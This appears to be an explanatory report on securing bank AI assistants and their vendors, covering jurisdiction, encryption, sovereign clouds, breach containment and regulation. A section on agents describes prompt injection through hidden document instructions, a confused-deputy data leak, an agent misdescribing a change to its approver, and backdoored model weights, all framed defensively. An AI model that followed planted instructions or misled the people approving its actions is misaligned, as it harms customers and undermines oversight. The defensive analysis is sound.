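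The provider doesn't normally keep prompts, but its monitoring program saves a copy in Frankfurt of any request that runs unusually slowly. The next morning, a support engineer in Bangalore opens the copy to find out what went wrong. Three weeks later, the labelling contractor shows the vendor's transcript of the chat to a reviewer in Manila.

The vendor truthfully said the data was "stored in Ireland", since its main copy never left Dublin, but this answer omitted the other copies and the people who could open them. European data protection authorities treat remote access from outside the EU as a transfer of the data, even if the file stays on a European disk.

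The bank can ask the provider to turn off overflow routing, but customers would then wait longer or get an error message whenever the Irish machines were full. Turning it off would also do nothing about the engineer or the reviewer, because neither depends on where the model runs.

### Laws that compel disclosure and laws that forbid it

| Law | What it compels or forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
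| US CLOUD Act | Compels providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it | In force |
| Section 702 of FISA, the US foreign surveillance law | Compels American providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person | Repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders still bind providers |
| EU data transfer rules | Forbid sending personal data out of the EU without an approved legal basis | In force |
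| Article 32 of the EU Data Act | Requires cloud providers to prevent unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU | Has applied since September 2025 |
| US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data | Forbids or restricts deals that give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' data | Took effect in April 2025 |
| Chinese intelligence and data laws | Compel companies to help the intelligence services, and forbid giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval | In force since 2017 and 2021 |

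The CLOUD Act applies to data in a provider's "possession, custody or control". Investigators need a warrant to get the content of a file or message, and the American judge who issues it must find good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The act can also reach American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and foreign companies that have American customers, according to the French Senate report *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025). A European supplier may therefore be within the act's reach. So may the bank itself if it has a branch in New York, whichever company hosts its data.

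Under Section 702, by contrast, a special court approves the programme's rules once a year, and the agencies choose individual targets themselves. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein (2026), who testified to Congress for stronger privacy protections, said that a 2024 amendment had greatly widened the range of American companies the government can compel to help. That range probably includes American inference providers.

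The repeal of FISA Section 702 has changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before June remain valid until they expire, and that the court can hold a provider in contempt for refusing to comply. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, unless Congress restores the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push to restore it before the new Congress meets. A bank choosing a supplier for five years shouldn't count on the repeal lasting.

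Under EU law, personal data can go freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate. Richard counts 15 such countries. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In the second ruling, the court found American surveillance disproportionate and the legal remedies for Europeans insufficient. The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that certify they follow its rules. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have certified. A young inference provider may not have, in which case the vendor needs another legal basis, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. An EU court rejected a first challenge to the framework in September 2025.

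EU law also limits how a supplier may respond to a foreign order. A foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A supplier that loses a challenge to an American warrant may therefore have to break either American or EU law. The Data Act similarly protects non-personal data, which might include the bank's fraud rules. Under a 2023 regulation, an authority in an EU country can also order a provider to produce electronic evidence regardless of where the data is.

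The Justice Department's rule regulates access to data as well as storage. It covers, for example, health or financial details of more than 10,000 Americans, even in encrypted or anonymised form. If an American hospital keeps its transcripts in Virginia but its labelling contractor employs reviewers in China, the hospital might need to impose specified security measures or end the arrangement. The rule exempts many ordinary financial transactions, so a bank would have to check which of its contracts the rule covers.

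Chinese law matters most to a firm that has a branch in China or buys a service from a Chinese company. Richard cites a French inquiry's concern that two articles of China's 2017 intelligence law, read together, could oblige Chinese companies to pass on foreigners' personal data. This risk applies to a chatbot that a Chinese company runs, but not to a Chinese model file that the bank's provider has downloaded and runs on machines in Ireland, because the chats never go to the model's publisher. Such a file could still contain a backdoor, but that problem is separate from jurisdiction.

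### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025, two managers of Microsoft France testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Pierre Lagarde said that since January the data of Microsoft's European customers had not left the EU in storage, in transit or during processing. The inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise's *Not sovereign* adds that the question concerned data from the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls.

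Both statements can be true, because Lagarde was describing where Microsoft keeps and processes data, and Carniaux was describing who can give Microsoft orders. A file can stay in Paris for years and leave only when an American court orders Microsoft to produce it.

Disclosures of this kind seem to be rare. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records testimony that representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave to another French inquiry on 13 May 2026. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, said the company had never handed over data from European public administrations and knew of one case involving a private company in the past three years. Carniaux had said a year earlier that no European company had been affected in recent years. The case may have happened since then, or the company may not have been European.

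AWS said it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that its count included secret requests. Google said American law prevented it from giving details, and that its published reports contain only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked how the other two companies could publish exact figures if some demands were secret. Latombe is not neutral, because he had brought the failed challenge to the Data Privacy Framework, but his objection is a good one. Google's witness also said that its French staff knew nothing more precise, so a witness can answer honestly without knowing the exact figures.

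The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked three times whether the companies would obey an American order if they lost every appeal. Google's witness said the company complied with judges' orders wherever it operated. Microsoft and AWS described their legal challenges and technical safeguards, and Chatelain took this to mean they would obey.

### Keys that the customer holds

De Bilbao also said that Microsoft cannot supply readable data if the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault. In this arrangement, the provider encrypts each stored file with a data key and locks that key with a master key that never leaves a device at the bank. To open the file, the provider's machine sends the bank's device a request to unlock the data key. The bank can refuse, and it has a record of each request. If the bank destroys the master key, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable,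 including copies the bank doesn't know about.

In sales documents, "customer-managed keys" often means that the customer sets the rules for a key that stays in the cloud company's own key service. This is weaker protection than the term suggests, because a court could order the company to use the key. Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign laws, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. The bank should therefore ask which company runs the machine that contains the master key.

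Even if the bank strictly controls the keys, encryption usually leaves account details and connection records readable, so an outsider could still learn which bank used the service and when. Controlling the keys also means that the bank loses its own archive if its key device breaks and the spare doesn't work.

The larger problem for AI is that a model needs readable text. It splits the customer's question into short pieces, converts the pieces into numbers and calculates a reply from those numbers. Encrypted text looks like random characters, so the model could not interpret the question. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted data, but they remain far too slow for ordinary use with large models. Customer-held keys can therefore protect the transcript in storage, but the inference provider's machine must have the prompt in readable form while it produces the reply.

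### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The program can read the customer's question, but a cloud administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Using confidential computing with a large model also requires AI chips that support it, as some newer ones do.

Before sending anything, the bank needs to confirm that the machine is protected, using a check called attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The bank's key device checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. It releases the key to the data only if both checks pass.

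This protection would seriously hinder an intruder who has stolen a cloud administrator's password. AWS makes a related claim that Nitro, its own security hardware, prevents AWS staff from accessing customers' data. Such designs also help against legal orders, because a cloud company can't easily hand over data it can't read. However, Microsoft and AWS were describing their own products at the hearing, and neither presented an outside test.

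Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the inference provider's program writes each prompt to an ordinary log, the text leaves the protected memory and anyone with access to the log can read it. Someone has to inspect the program before it is used, and again after every update. The bank also has to trust the chip's maker, which will often be an American company even if the cloud company is French.

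Someone with physical access to a server can also defeat the chip protection meant to stop a cloud company from reading its customers' data. In 2025 academic researchers did this on recent Intel and AMD chips by attaching cheap equipment to the servers' memory. The chip makers generally don't promise to withstand such attacks. A thief in another country can't use this method, but the company that owns the building could, and many customers buy the protection because it is supposed to keep the cloud company itself from looking.

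### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep foreign governments from controlling it or obtaining its data. Companies use the label for quite different arrangements.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It testified that European staff run the service from inside the EU, separately from the rest of AWS, and that the service could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. This arrangement addresses concerns about storage, processing and staff access well. But Amazon still owns the service, and an American court might decide that the parent company controls its subsidiary's data.

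France has a stricter test, ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification, which combines technical security requirements with protection against foreign laws. Google's representative said that Google could not qualify because it is an American company. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, and has an observer's seat there without a vote or a veto. S3NS received the qualification in December 2025 for its infrastructure, platforms and containers. The qualification doesn't cover finished software, so an assistant that the bank's vendor ran on S3NS would still need its own security checks.

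Microsoft supplies technology to a similar company, Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini. According to PPC Land, Microsoft has acknowledged that losing the technological link with the United States would affect Bleu. French ownership can protect the data from an American warrant, but Bleu still depends on Microsoft for security updates.

Richard cites an estimate by France's national auditors that a SecNumCloud service costs 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary one. A bank that spends €1 million a year on ordinary hosting would pay an extra €250,000 to €400,000 a year, money that could otherwise pay for several security engineers. SecNumCloud has no EU-wide equivalent. France argued that a planned European certificate should include protection against foreign laws. A 2023 draft included it, but drafts since April 2024 have not. Richard notes that Germany's support had faded after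 AWS announced a €7.8 billion investment there.

Moving to a European supplier is possible but can take years. France's Health Data Hub, a platform for medical research, chose Microsoft's cloud in 2019 and was still the subject of political argument when Carniaux testified. A participant in a separate hearing at the Assemblée nationale reported that the platform had selected Scaleway, a French company, in 2026.

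### Two ways to host the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's vendor can choose between two inference providers.

| | American provider | French provider |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ireland | France |
| Processing | Ireland, with overflow to Virginia | France, at a single data centre |
| Staff access | Ireland, India and the United States | France, with a night team in Tunisia |
| Owner | An American company | A French company with no American business |
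| Keys | The provider | The provider |

Both suppliers store data in the EU, but their full answers show different risks. The American provider is subject to US legal orders and sends some prompts to Virginia. The French provider gives staff outside the EU access to its logs, and a fire at one site could stop the service. A questionnaire that covered only storage would miss these differences.

The bank could ask for another region, choose another inference provider, keep the keys to the logs itself, or stop sending certain details.

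| Exposure | Another region | Another provider | Keys at the bank | Not sending the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow to Virginia | No effect unless the bank also bans overflow | Ends it if the new provider stays in the EU | No effect | Ends it |
| American order for stored logs | No effect | Ends it if American law doesn't reach the new provider | The provider has only encrypted logs | Ends it |
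| Night team opening logs | No effect | Depends on the new provider's staff | The bank can refuse access | Ends it |
| Fire at the only data centre | A second region keeps the service running | A standby provider does the same | No effect | No effect |
| Thief with the vendor's token | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Withholding private details from the model is the most effective way to reduce the risk of disclosure, and often the cheapest. For the model to explain a declined payment, the bank may need to tell it that the card had expired, but not the card number or the customer's name. The bank can't withhold everything, though, because customers will type private details into the chat themselves.

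Moving data from Ireland to another region of the same American provider would achieve little, because the disk's location changes but the owner, the staff and the keys stay the same. A bank might well make this change first, since it can be as simple as choosing another option from a menu.

An ordinary retail bank could reasonably choose the American provider with overflow switched off, the log keys held by the bank and a second European region. Few disclosures to American authorities are known, while thefts from suppliers are common. A bank whose customers include government ministers or companies under American sanctions could reasonably decide that the supplier's ownership matters more. It would also have to consider that a foreign government might order the supplier to cut off the service, which encryption keys cannot prevent.

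### Does keeping data in one country make it safer?

Some governments require firms to keep certain data inside the country, a policy called localisation. This does not by itself stop a thief who has valid credentials. The intruder who copied Uber's licence images needed only a provider's credentials. A thief in Brazil could use a vendor's stolen token to reach a bank's records whether they were in Lisbon, Dublin or Virginia. The bank can reject logins from unexpected countries, but the thief can rent a machine in an expected one for a few euros.

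The better argument for localisation is legal control. If the data, the staff and the owner are all in France, French courts decide who may see the data, and French supervisors can inspect the premises without asking another government. A foreign state would also find it harder to have the service switched off. These benefits depend on where the owner and staff are as much as on where the data is stored, so a rule that covers only storage provides few of them. Local hosting also does not protect customers from their own government. Google's representative said the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them.

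Opponents of localisation reply that it splits security work among many providers. A cloud company that operates worldwide can notice an attack on a customer in Japan and block it in Portugal an hour later. Twenty national providers would need twenty security teams, and some would be slow to install updates. AWS told the inquiry that it had blocked more than 300 million ransomware attempts in 2025. The figure is weak evidence of how well customers were protected, because it leaves out the attempts that succeeded, and AWS has an obvious interest in the argument. A small national provider would still plausibly see fewer attacks and learn more slowly from them.

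Neither the French hearings nor Richard's report compares breach rates at firms that keep data in their own country with rates at similar firms that don't. Even a comparison of SecNumCloud customers with others would be hard to interpret, because the qualification includes technical requirements that could improve security in any country. There is therefore little evidence that localisation either reduces or increases theft.

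The evidence about physical damage is much stronger. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf. AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that the damage impaired services that banks and government bodies relied on.

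AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The Emirati region has three, and AWS described two of them as significantly impaired in a status message quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept operating, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the damaged zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power cut, which usually affects one building, but much less well against a war, which can affect sites across the country.

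AWS recommended that customers move their work to other regions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). A bank that had to keep every copy of its data in the Emirates could not have followed this advice without breaking the rule or getting an exemption. Ukraine had faced the same difficulty, and its parliament relaxed the restrictions on storing government data abroad about a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. AWS told the French inquiry that it then helped secure more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian authorities, out of reach of attacks on local data centres.

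A country can get much of the legal benefit of localisation without keeping every copy of its data at home. A bank could store an encrypted backup abroad and keep the master key in its own country. A foreign court could then seize the backup but not read it, and a drone strike at home would not destroy the only copy. The bank would also need a spare master key somewhere safe, since the same strike might destroy the original.

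But a backup alone doesn't restart the assistant. The bank would also need AI chips in the second country, a copy of the model there, and permission to process readable chats abroad during an emergency. It should arrange all three in advance, because after an attack on a whole region many other customers would want the same machines.

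## Limiting what a breached supplier can reach

The bank chooses what the software vendor's token can access and what data the vendor receives, so it can limit in advance how much a thief with that token would get. Moving the assistant to another country or inference provider would not stop such a thief. The bank can start by assuming that an intruder is already inside the vendor's systems and listing what the intruder has. In the invented case, that is a year of transcripts and a token that can read any customer's transactions at any hour.

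### Sending less data and removing passwords

Giving a vendor less data limits what an intruder can copy. The assistant can explain a declined card using the last ten transactions, so the bank has no reason to let it fetch two years of them. Deleting old copies also helps. Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, advises companies to set an expiry date for the copies a vendor works on. If Uber had deleted each licence image 30 days after its provider processed it, the intruder would have found at most about a month of images. Public accounts of the breach don't give the images' ages, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the 149,346 people this would have spared.

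Notion's losses were smaller because, as Notion reports, its transcripts did not include the results of tool calls, meaning the material its AI had fetched to answer a question. A thief could read a question about a contract, and perhaps a reply that quoted it, but not the contract itself. However, sending a supplier less data leaves engineers with less to work with when they investigate a bad answer.

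Passwords and keys need separate treatment because leaking a few of them can do more harm than leaking thousands of ordinary records. Software can search records for credentials before anyone shares the records. It finds many keys easily because issuers often start each one with the same few characters. A password such as "lisbon-spring-42" looks like ordinary text, so a search can miss it.

A safer design keeps the credential out of the record. The agent writes its request with a placeholder, and a separate program swaps in the real key as the request leaves. The agent never sees the key, so the record of its session can't contain it. After the October attack, Cursor added scanning for secrets to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. Scanning finds credentials only after someone has stored them, but it covers places that the placeholder design doesn't. The attacker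 also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

### Narrow keys that expire soon

Token A, in the invented bank's assistant, gives access to every customer's transactions and works until someone cancels it. The bank could instead issue a new token each time a customer opens a chat, valid for 15 minutes and only for that customer's account. With 20,000 chats spread evenly over a day, about 200 such tokens would be valid at any moment. A thief who copied all of them once, without staying to collect new ones, would get the transactions of about 200 customers.

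A thief who stayed inside the vendor's systems could collect each new token as it arrived and reach as many as 40,000 customers over two days. That is still fewer than the 200,000 whose records the imagined thief copied in a weekend with Token A. The bank would have to build and maintain the program that issues the tokens, and the assistant would stop working whenever that program failed.

Cursor's key for Fireworks was already narrow, but the bucket it opened held credentials that the attacker used in the autumn of 2026. Most of the records in the bucket dated from 2025, so if the credentials had expired after a week, nearly all of them would have been useless by then.

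Both companies also describe access limits that worked. Uber told regulators that the stolen credentials gave no access to its other systems. Cursor releases its own program from a separate code system, and the attacker never entered that system or obtained the keys that sign its releases. With that access, the attacker might have sent malicious code to everyone who used Cursor, instead of at most 5,000 people who requested one extension. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are better evidence for narrow access than most advice on the subject offers.

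### Accepting keys only from expected networks

A bank can also limit the network addresses from which it accepts a token. If the vendor's program always connects from the same four addresses, the bank can reject Token A from any other, so a thief who copies it to a laptop can't use it from there. After the attack, Cursor expanded these restrictions across its service providers "where possible". Some outside services don't offer them.

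The restriction does not stop an intruder working inside the vendor's systems, because those requests come from approved addresses. It is also weak if the vendor shares its outgoing addresses with other customers of the same cloud service, since a thief could rent a machine there. It can also cause outages, because the bank will block its own assistant if the vendor moves to new machines without telling it.

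### Why Uber received no alert

Uber's Cloud Security team oversaw the storage but received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials", according to the notice that Delgado quotes. An alarm triggered by failed logins or unknown accounts does not go off when an intruder successfully logs in to a known account.

This explanation is incomplete, because a company can also monitor what an account does after it logs in. Delgado suggests alerts for when someone uses valid credentials from a new location, in unusual volumes, or to open data the vendor doesn't normally open. It is uncertain whether such alerts would have worked at Uber, because the intruder read the same kind of licence images that the provider was hired to read, apparently by a route Uber had approved. If the provider usually processed images in large batches, the volume may not have seemed unusual either.

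This is easier for the invented bank, whose customers normally cause about 830 look-ups an hour. The weekend thief added 4,200, so an alert set at double the usual rate would go off within the first hour. It would also go off on paydays, when many customers check their accounts, and someone would have to investigate each time. A patient thief could stay below the limit by adding only 80 look-ups an hour, but would then need 104 days to copy 200,000 records.

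The bank can do better by comparing its app's record of which customers have opened a chat with its database's record of whose transactions the vendor has looked up. A look-up for a customer who hasn't opened a chat is suspicious even if it happens only once. This check is easy to run, and a thief can't evade it by spacing out the look-ups, but they could still copy the records of customers who are chatting at the time.

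Someone also has to read the alerts. The intruder at Hugging Face moved between internal systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day. A bank that wants one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week needs at least five people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

### Cutting the connection

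Uber and Notion both disconnected within a day of their first warnings, but in each case the intruder had already copied the data.

Cutting off Fireworks did not end Cursor's incident either, because the attacker no longer needed Fireworks. Cursor describes discovering the intruder before it describes the tampered extension of 29 October, but gives no date for the discovery. If the account is in chronological order, the attacker still had a working credential after Cursor had begun replacing credentials. Cursor blocked the last activity it saw, on 1 November.

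Cursor eventually replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had. It also switched off internal and customer-facing services "well beyond what the evidence required", which temporarily disrupted some features. Where customers' own keys had leaked, it asked the companies that had issued the keys to cancel them. A bank could also ask issuers to cancel leaked keys, avoiding the hours it might take to reach each customer's administrator.

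A bank can prepare by cancelling the vendor's token as a drill on a quiet morning and timing how long it takes. It would learn whether anyone on the night shift has permission to do this. It might also find that some connections stay open after the token is cancelled, because many systems check a credential only when a session starts.

The attack on Cursor used three credentials in turn: the key to the shared bucket, the credentials stored inside it, and the credential for the extension cache. The attack on Uber used only the provider's credentials for the storage.

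| Measure | Effect on the Cursor attack | Effect on the Uber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send less data | Fewer records in the bucket to search | Fewer images to copy |
| Remove credentials from records | Breaks the second link | None |
| Narrow keys | Bucket key was already narrow; narrower internal credentials might break the third link | Already kept the intruder out of other systems |
| Short-lived keys | Probably break the second link | Break the link only if the intruder couldn't get a fresh key from the provider |
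| Expected networks only | Breaks the first link if the attacker used the key from elsewhere | Little, if the intruder used the provider's approved route |
| Watching for unusual use | Found the intruder, but too late to stop the extension | Might have cut the copying short |
| Quick cut-off | Stops further copying, but the copied credentials still work | Too late, since the warning came two days after the intruder got in |

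These entries are inferences from public accounts, and nobody has rerun either attack with the measures in place. They suggest that Cursor could have stopped its attacker most easily by removing credentials from the records. Uber had no equally good point at which to stop the attack, but it could have reduced the loss most reliably by keeping fewer images.

### Limits for agents that use outside tools

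An agent needs the same limits as a vendor, but someone can also misuse it just by giving it text to read. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes agents that follow instructions hidden in a document or exceed the authority of the person asking. According to the report, such weaknesses generally appear only when someone interacts with the running agent, so a bank can't find them by reading the code.

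Suppose a customer asks the assistant for her neighbour's transactions. If the assistant uses Token A, which also covers the neighbour's account, only the model's judgement prevents a leak, and a clever enough request may get past it. If the token covers only the customer's own account, the bank's database will reject the request even if the model tries to carry it out. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing access the requester doesn't have.

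Each agent should have its own identity, with no more rights than its current task needs. A managed service provider that runs one agent for 40 clients could give it a separate account at each client, so that an intruder who steals one account reaches only one client. The logs would also show whether a change came from the agent or from a technician.

A person should approve an agent's serious actions, such as changing the phone number that receives a customer's login codes, but not routine ones such as reading a balance. The approval screen should show the exact change, taken directly from the bank's systems, because an agent that has read hostile instructions might describe the change misleadingly. Approval requests should also be few, because a technician who has to approve a hundred password resets a day will soon click "yes" without reading. The provider might therefore require approval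 only for resets of administrators' accounts, perhaps two a day.

The bank can also restrict which outside addresses the agent's machine may contact. The malicious LiteLLM versions sent stolen keys to a domain that the project didn't own, and a machine that could contact only approved addresses would not have delivered them. The restriction is weaker when the attacker uses a service the bank allows. The intruder at Hugging Face ran its control servers on public services, and a poisoned skill could hide transactions in ordinary web searches. The bank can prevent leaks through searches by not giving web search to an agent that reads private data.

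The case for these limits is strong, but it rests on reasoning about how agents work. None of the incidents described so far allows a comparison between firms that restricted their agents and firms that didn't.

### Running the model in-house

A bank can remove the inference provider by downloading an open model and running it on machines it owns or rents, so that the provider no longer receives its prompts. If the bank rents the machines, it still depends on a cloud company. The software vendor also keeps its transcripts and its token unless the bank takes over the assistant's program as well.

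In return, the bank takes on the provider's work. It has to check the model file for malicious code and backdoors, and keep the serving software up to date. Yang and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary security tools do this badly:

- Many AI programs are too new to be in the databases that scanners use to recognise software.
- Their version numbers are irregular. The model server llama.cpp numbers its builds in the style of "b7824", so a scanner that expects "2.3.1" may not be able to tell whether a flaw affects the installed copy.
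- Scanners mostly look for the classic flaws of websites, while the worst problems with AI servers are often simple ones, such as a missing password.

Tencent's free scanner has more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI programs. It separates confirmed flaws from those inferred only from a version number. A bank would need that distinction to decide what to fix first.

A server without a password lets a stranger use the bank's expensive chips, copy or alter its models and, with some programs, run commands on the machine. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but if someone changes that setting, it accepts requests from other machines without a password. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco found more than 1,100 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and about 20% of them had models ready to use.

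In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were on home connections, so the total does not show how often banks or hospitals leave Ollama hosts exposed. It may also include some machines more than once, because the address of a home connection can change.

Cost often decides whether to host a model in-house. If a hosted model costs half a cent per chat (an invented price), the bank's 20,000 daily chats come to €36,500 a year. Five engineers to look after the bank's own servers at all hours, at €80,000 each, would cost €400,000 a year, not counting hardware. In-house hosting makes more sense for a bank that already has such a team or would use the servers for many other things. A small hospital with two IT staff would probably be safer using a competent provider and sending it very little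 data.

Running its own model also helped Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading models from commercial providers. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. With it, the company reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched in hours, instead of the days it would usually expect.

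The company adds that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems during this work. The requests that the hosted models blocked had presumably already reached the providers, so this benefit applies only to the later analysis. The company also estimated the time saving itself. Still, its advice to choose and test such a model before an incident is sensible, and much cheaper to follow than moving an entire customer service operation in-house. One reader commented under the disclosure that four small desktop AI machines can run GLM-5.2, though Hugging Face didn't confirm this. A bank could test its chosen model on the logs of an old incident.

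### Replacing a supplier

A bank will hesitate to cut off a breached vendor if it has no replacement. Cursor and Notion both stopped using Fireworks to run models, but neither has published the cost of the change.

An exit plan is a firm's written account of how it would replace a supplier or manage without it. For the assistant, the obvious plan is to return the work to people. The bank should test that plan, because if each of the 20,000 daily chats became a five-minute phone call, it would need about 240 people on seven-hour shifts, and it can't find that many in an afternoon. If 5% of the chats concern lost or stolen cards, 12 people could handle those while other customers wait or use the website. The bank needs to choose those 12 people in advance and keep them in practice.

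A second inference provider would keep the assistant running. Switching is easiest if both providers offer the same open model, because the bank can keep its prompts and most of its test results. Moving between two companies' private models takes longer, since the same instructions can produce quite different replies. The bank should regularly send some real work through the second provider, or at least practise the switch. Otherwise it may discover during an emergency that its account has expired or its usage limit is too low.

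Two providers give much less protection if they share a supplier. Suppose each is out of service on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once every 27 years. If half of each provider's failures come from a cloud company they both use, both will be down on nearly two days a year. Three companies dominate cloud services for British financial firms, so a bank that picks two providers without asking about their hosting could easily choose two that use the same cloud company.

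A shared model causes a similar problem. Using identical weights at both providers makes switching easy, but if the weights contain a backdoor, the trigger works at both. A bank that worries more about outages than backdoors might accept this risk and require only separate cloud companies. For a payment system, it might also pay for a second, different model and the extra testing.

A second provider also gives thieves another place to steal customer data from. If each provider has a 2% yearly chance of a breach that exposes customers' chats, using both raises the bank's risk to about 4%. The bank can avoid most of the increase by keeping customer data out of the standby account and testing it with invented chats.

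## What regulators require and what contracts can enforce

A bank can shorten how long an access token lasts on its own, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to hear about a breach promptly, inspect the vendor's systems or recover its own data. Most financial regulators have little direct power over the vendor, so they require the bank to obtain that cooperation by contract. The bank then has to persuade the vendor to agree to the terms, and it must find out if the vendor breaks them.

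### Before the bank signs

The EU's DORA, which EUR-Lex lists as in force, requires a bank to make several checks before signing a contract with a technology supplier. Under Article 28, the bank must assess the supplier's suitability, look for conflicts of interest and decide whether the service will support a critical or important function. That last decision affects the contract most, because Article 30 requires much stronger terms for services that support such functions.

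| What the contract must provide | Any technology service | Critical or important function |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of work and data, with advance notice of changes | Yes | Yes |
| Help after an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Return of data when the contract ends or the supplier fails | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of developments that could seriously affect the service | No | Yes |
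| Tested continuity plans | No | Yes |
| Rights of access, inspection and audit | No | Yes |
| A transition period for moving to another supplier | No | Yes |

If a bank decides that its chat assistant isn't critical, it can still ask for an audit clause, but the vendor can refuse and the bank can lawfully sign the contract without one.

Article 29 also requires the bank to consider whether it would be relying on one supplier, or on closely connected ones, for several critical services. New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, addressed the same issue in September 2026. Pape (2026) notes in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the department's earlier vendor guidance had not covered it. A bank can assess its own contracts, but it can't see whether many other banks have chosen the same vendor.

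The earlier guidance, from October 2025, added no new requirements to New York's cybersecurity regulation, according to Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Publishes Industry Guidance on Managing Cyber Risks* (2025). The guidance recommends contract terms on encryption, breach notices, data locations and subcontractors, and, where relevant, limits on how the vendor uses AI and trains models. A clause on training would settle whether the bank's vendor may train models on customers' chats. When the contract ends, the bank should cancel the vendor's access and get written confirmation that the vendor has destroyed private data.

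Federal banking regulators issued joint guidance in 2023 that covers the same stages, from choosing a supplier to ending the contract. The guidance isn't binding as DORA is, but examiners use it to assess banks. American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* (2025) reports that regulators still hold banks responsible for their suppliers' risks.

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient information for it. If that supplier passes the information to an inference provider, the two of them need an agreement too, and the same applies to each subcontractor further down the chain. A cloud company needs one even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. The health department can also fine a business associate directly for poor security, a power over suppliers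 that most banking rules don't provide. But the hospital signs agreements only with its direct suppliers, and HIPAA doesn't require it to find out who signed the others.

### When the vendor changes its own suppliers

The EU has more detailed rules for subcontractors that support critical or important functions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), also in force, requires the bank to decide before signing whether the vendor may use subcontractors. The vendor must be able to identify every subcontractor that supports the function, and it remains responsible for their work.

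If the vendor later wants to replace its inference provider, it has to tell the bank early enough for the bank to assess the risk. The contract sets a notice period, and the vendor can't make the change until the bank has approved it or let the period pass without objecting. If the vendor goes ahead despite an objection, the contract can let the bank terminate.

This procedure suits a planned change better than an emergency. After a breach like the one at Fireworks, a vendor with a 30-day notice period might have to keep using the breached provider for a month or switch off the assistant. The regulation requires only a "reasonable" notice period, so the bank could agree to a much shorter one for emergencies. It could also approve a standby provider in advance.

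The rules also leave out some companies and people an attacker could exploit, because they apply only to subcontractors that provide technology services supporting the critical function. The company that hosted Fireworks' development machines might not qualify, and neither would the volunteers who write open-source code.

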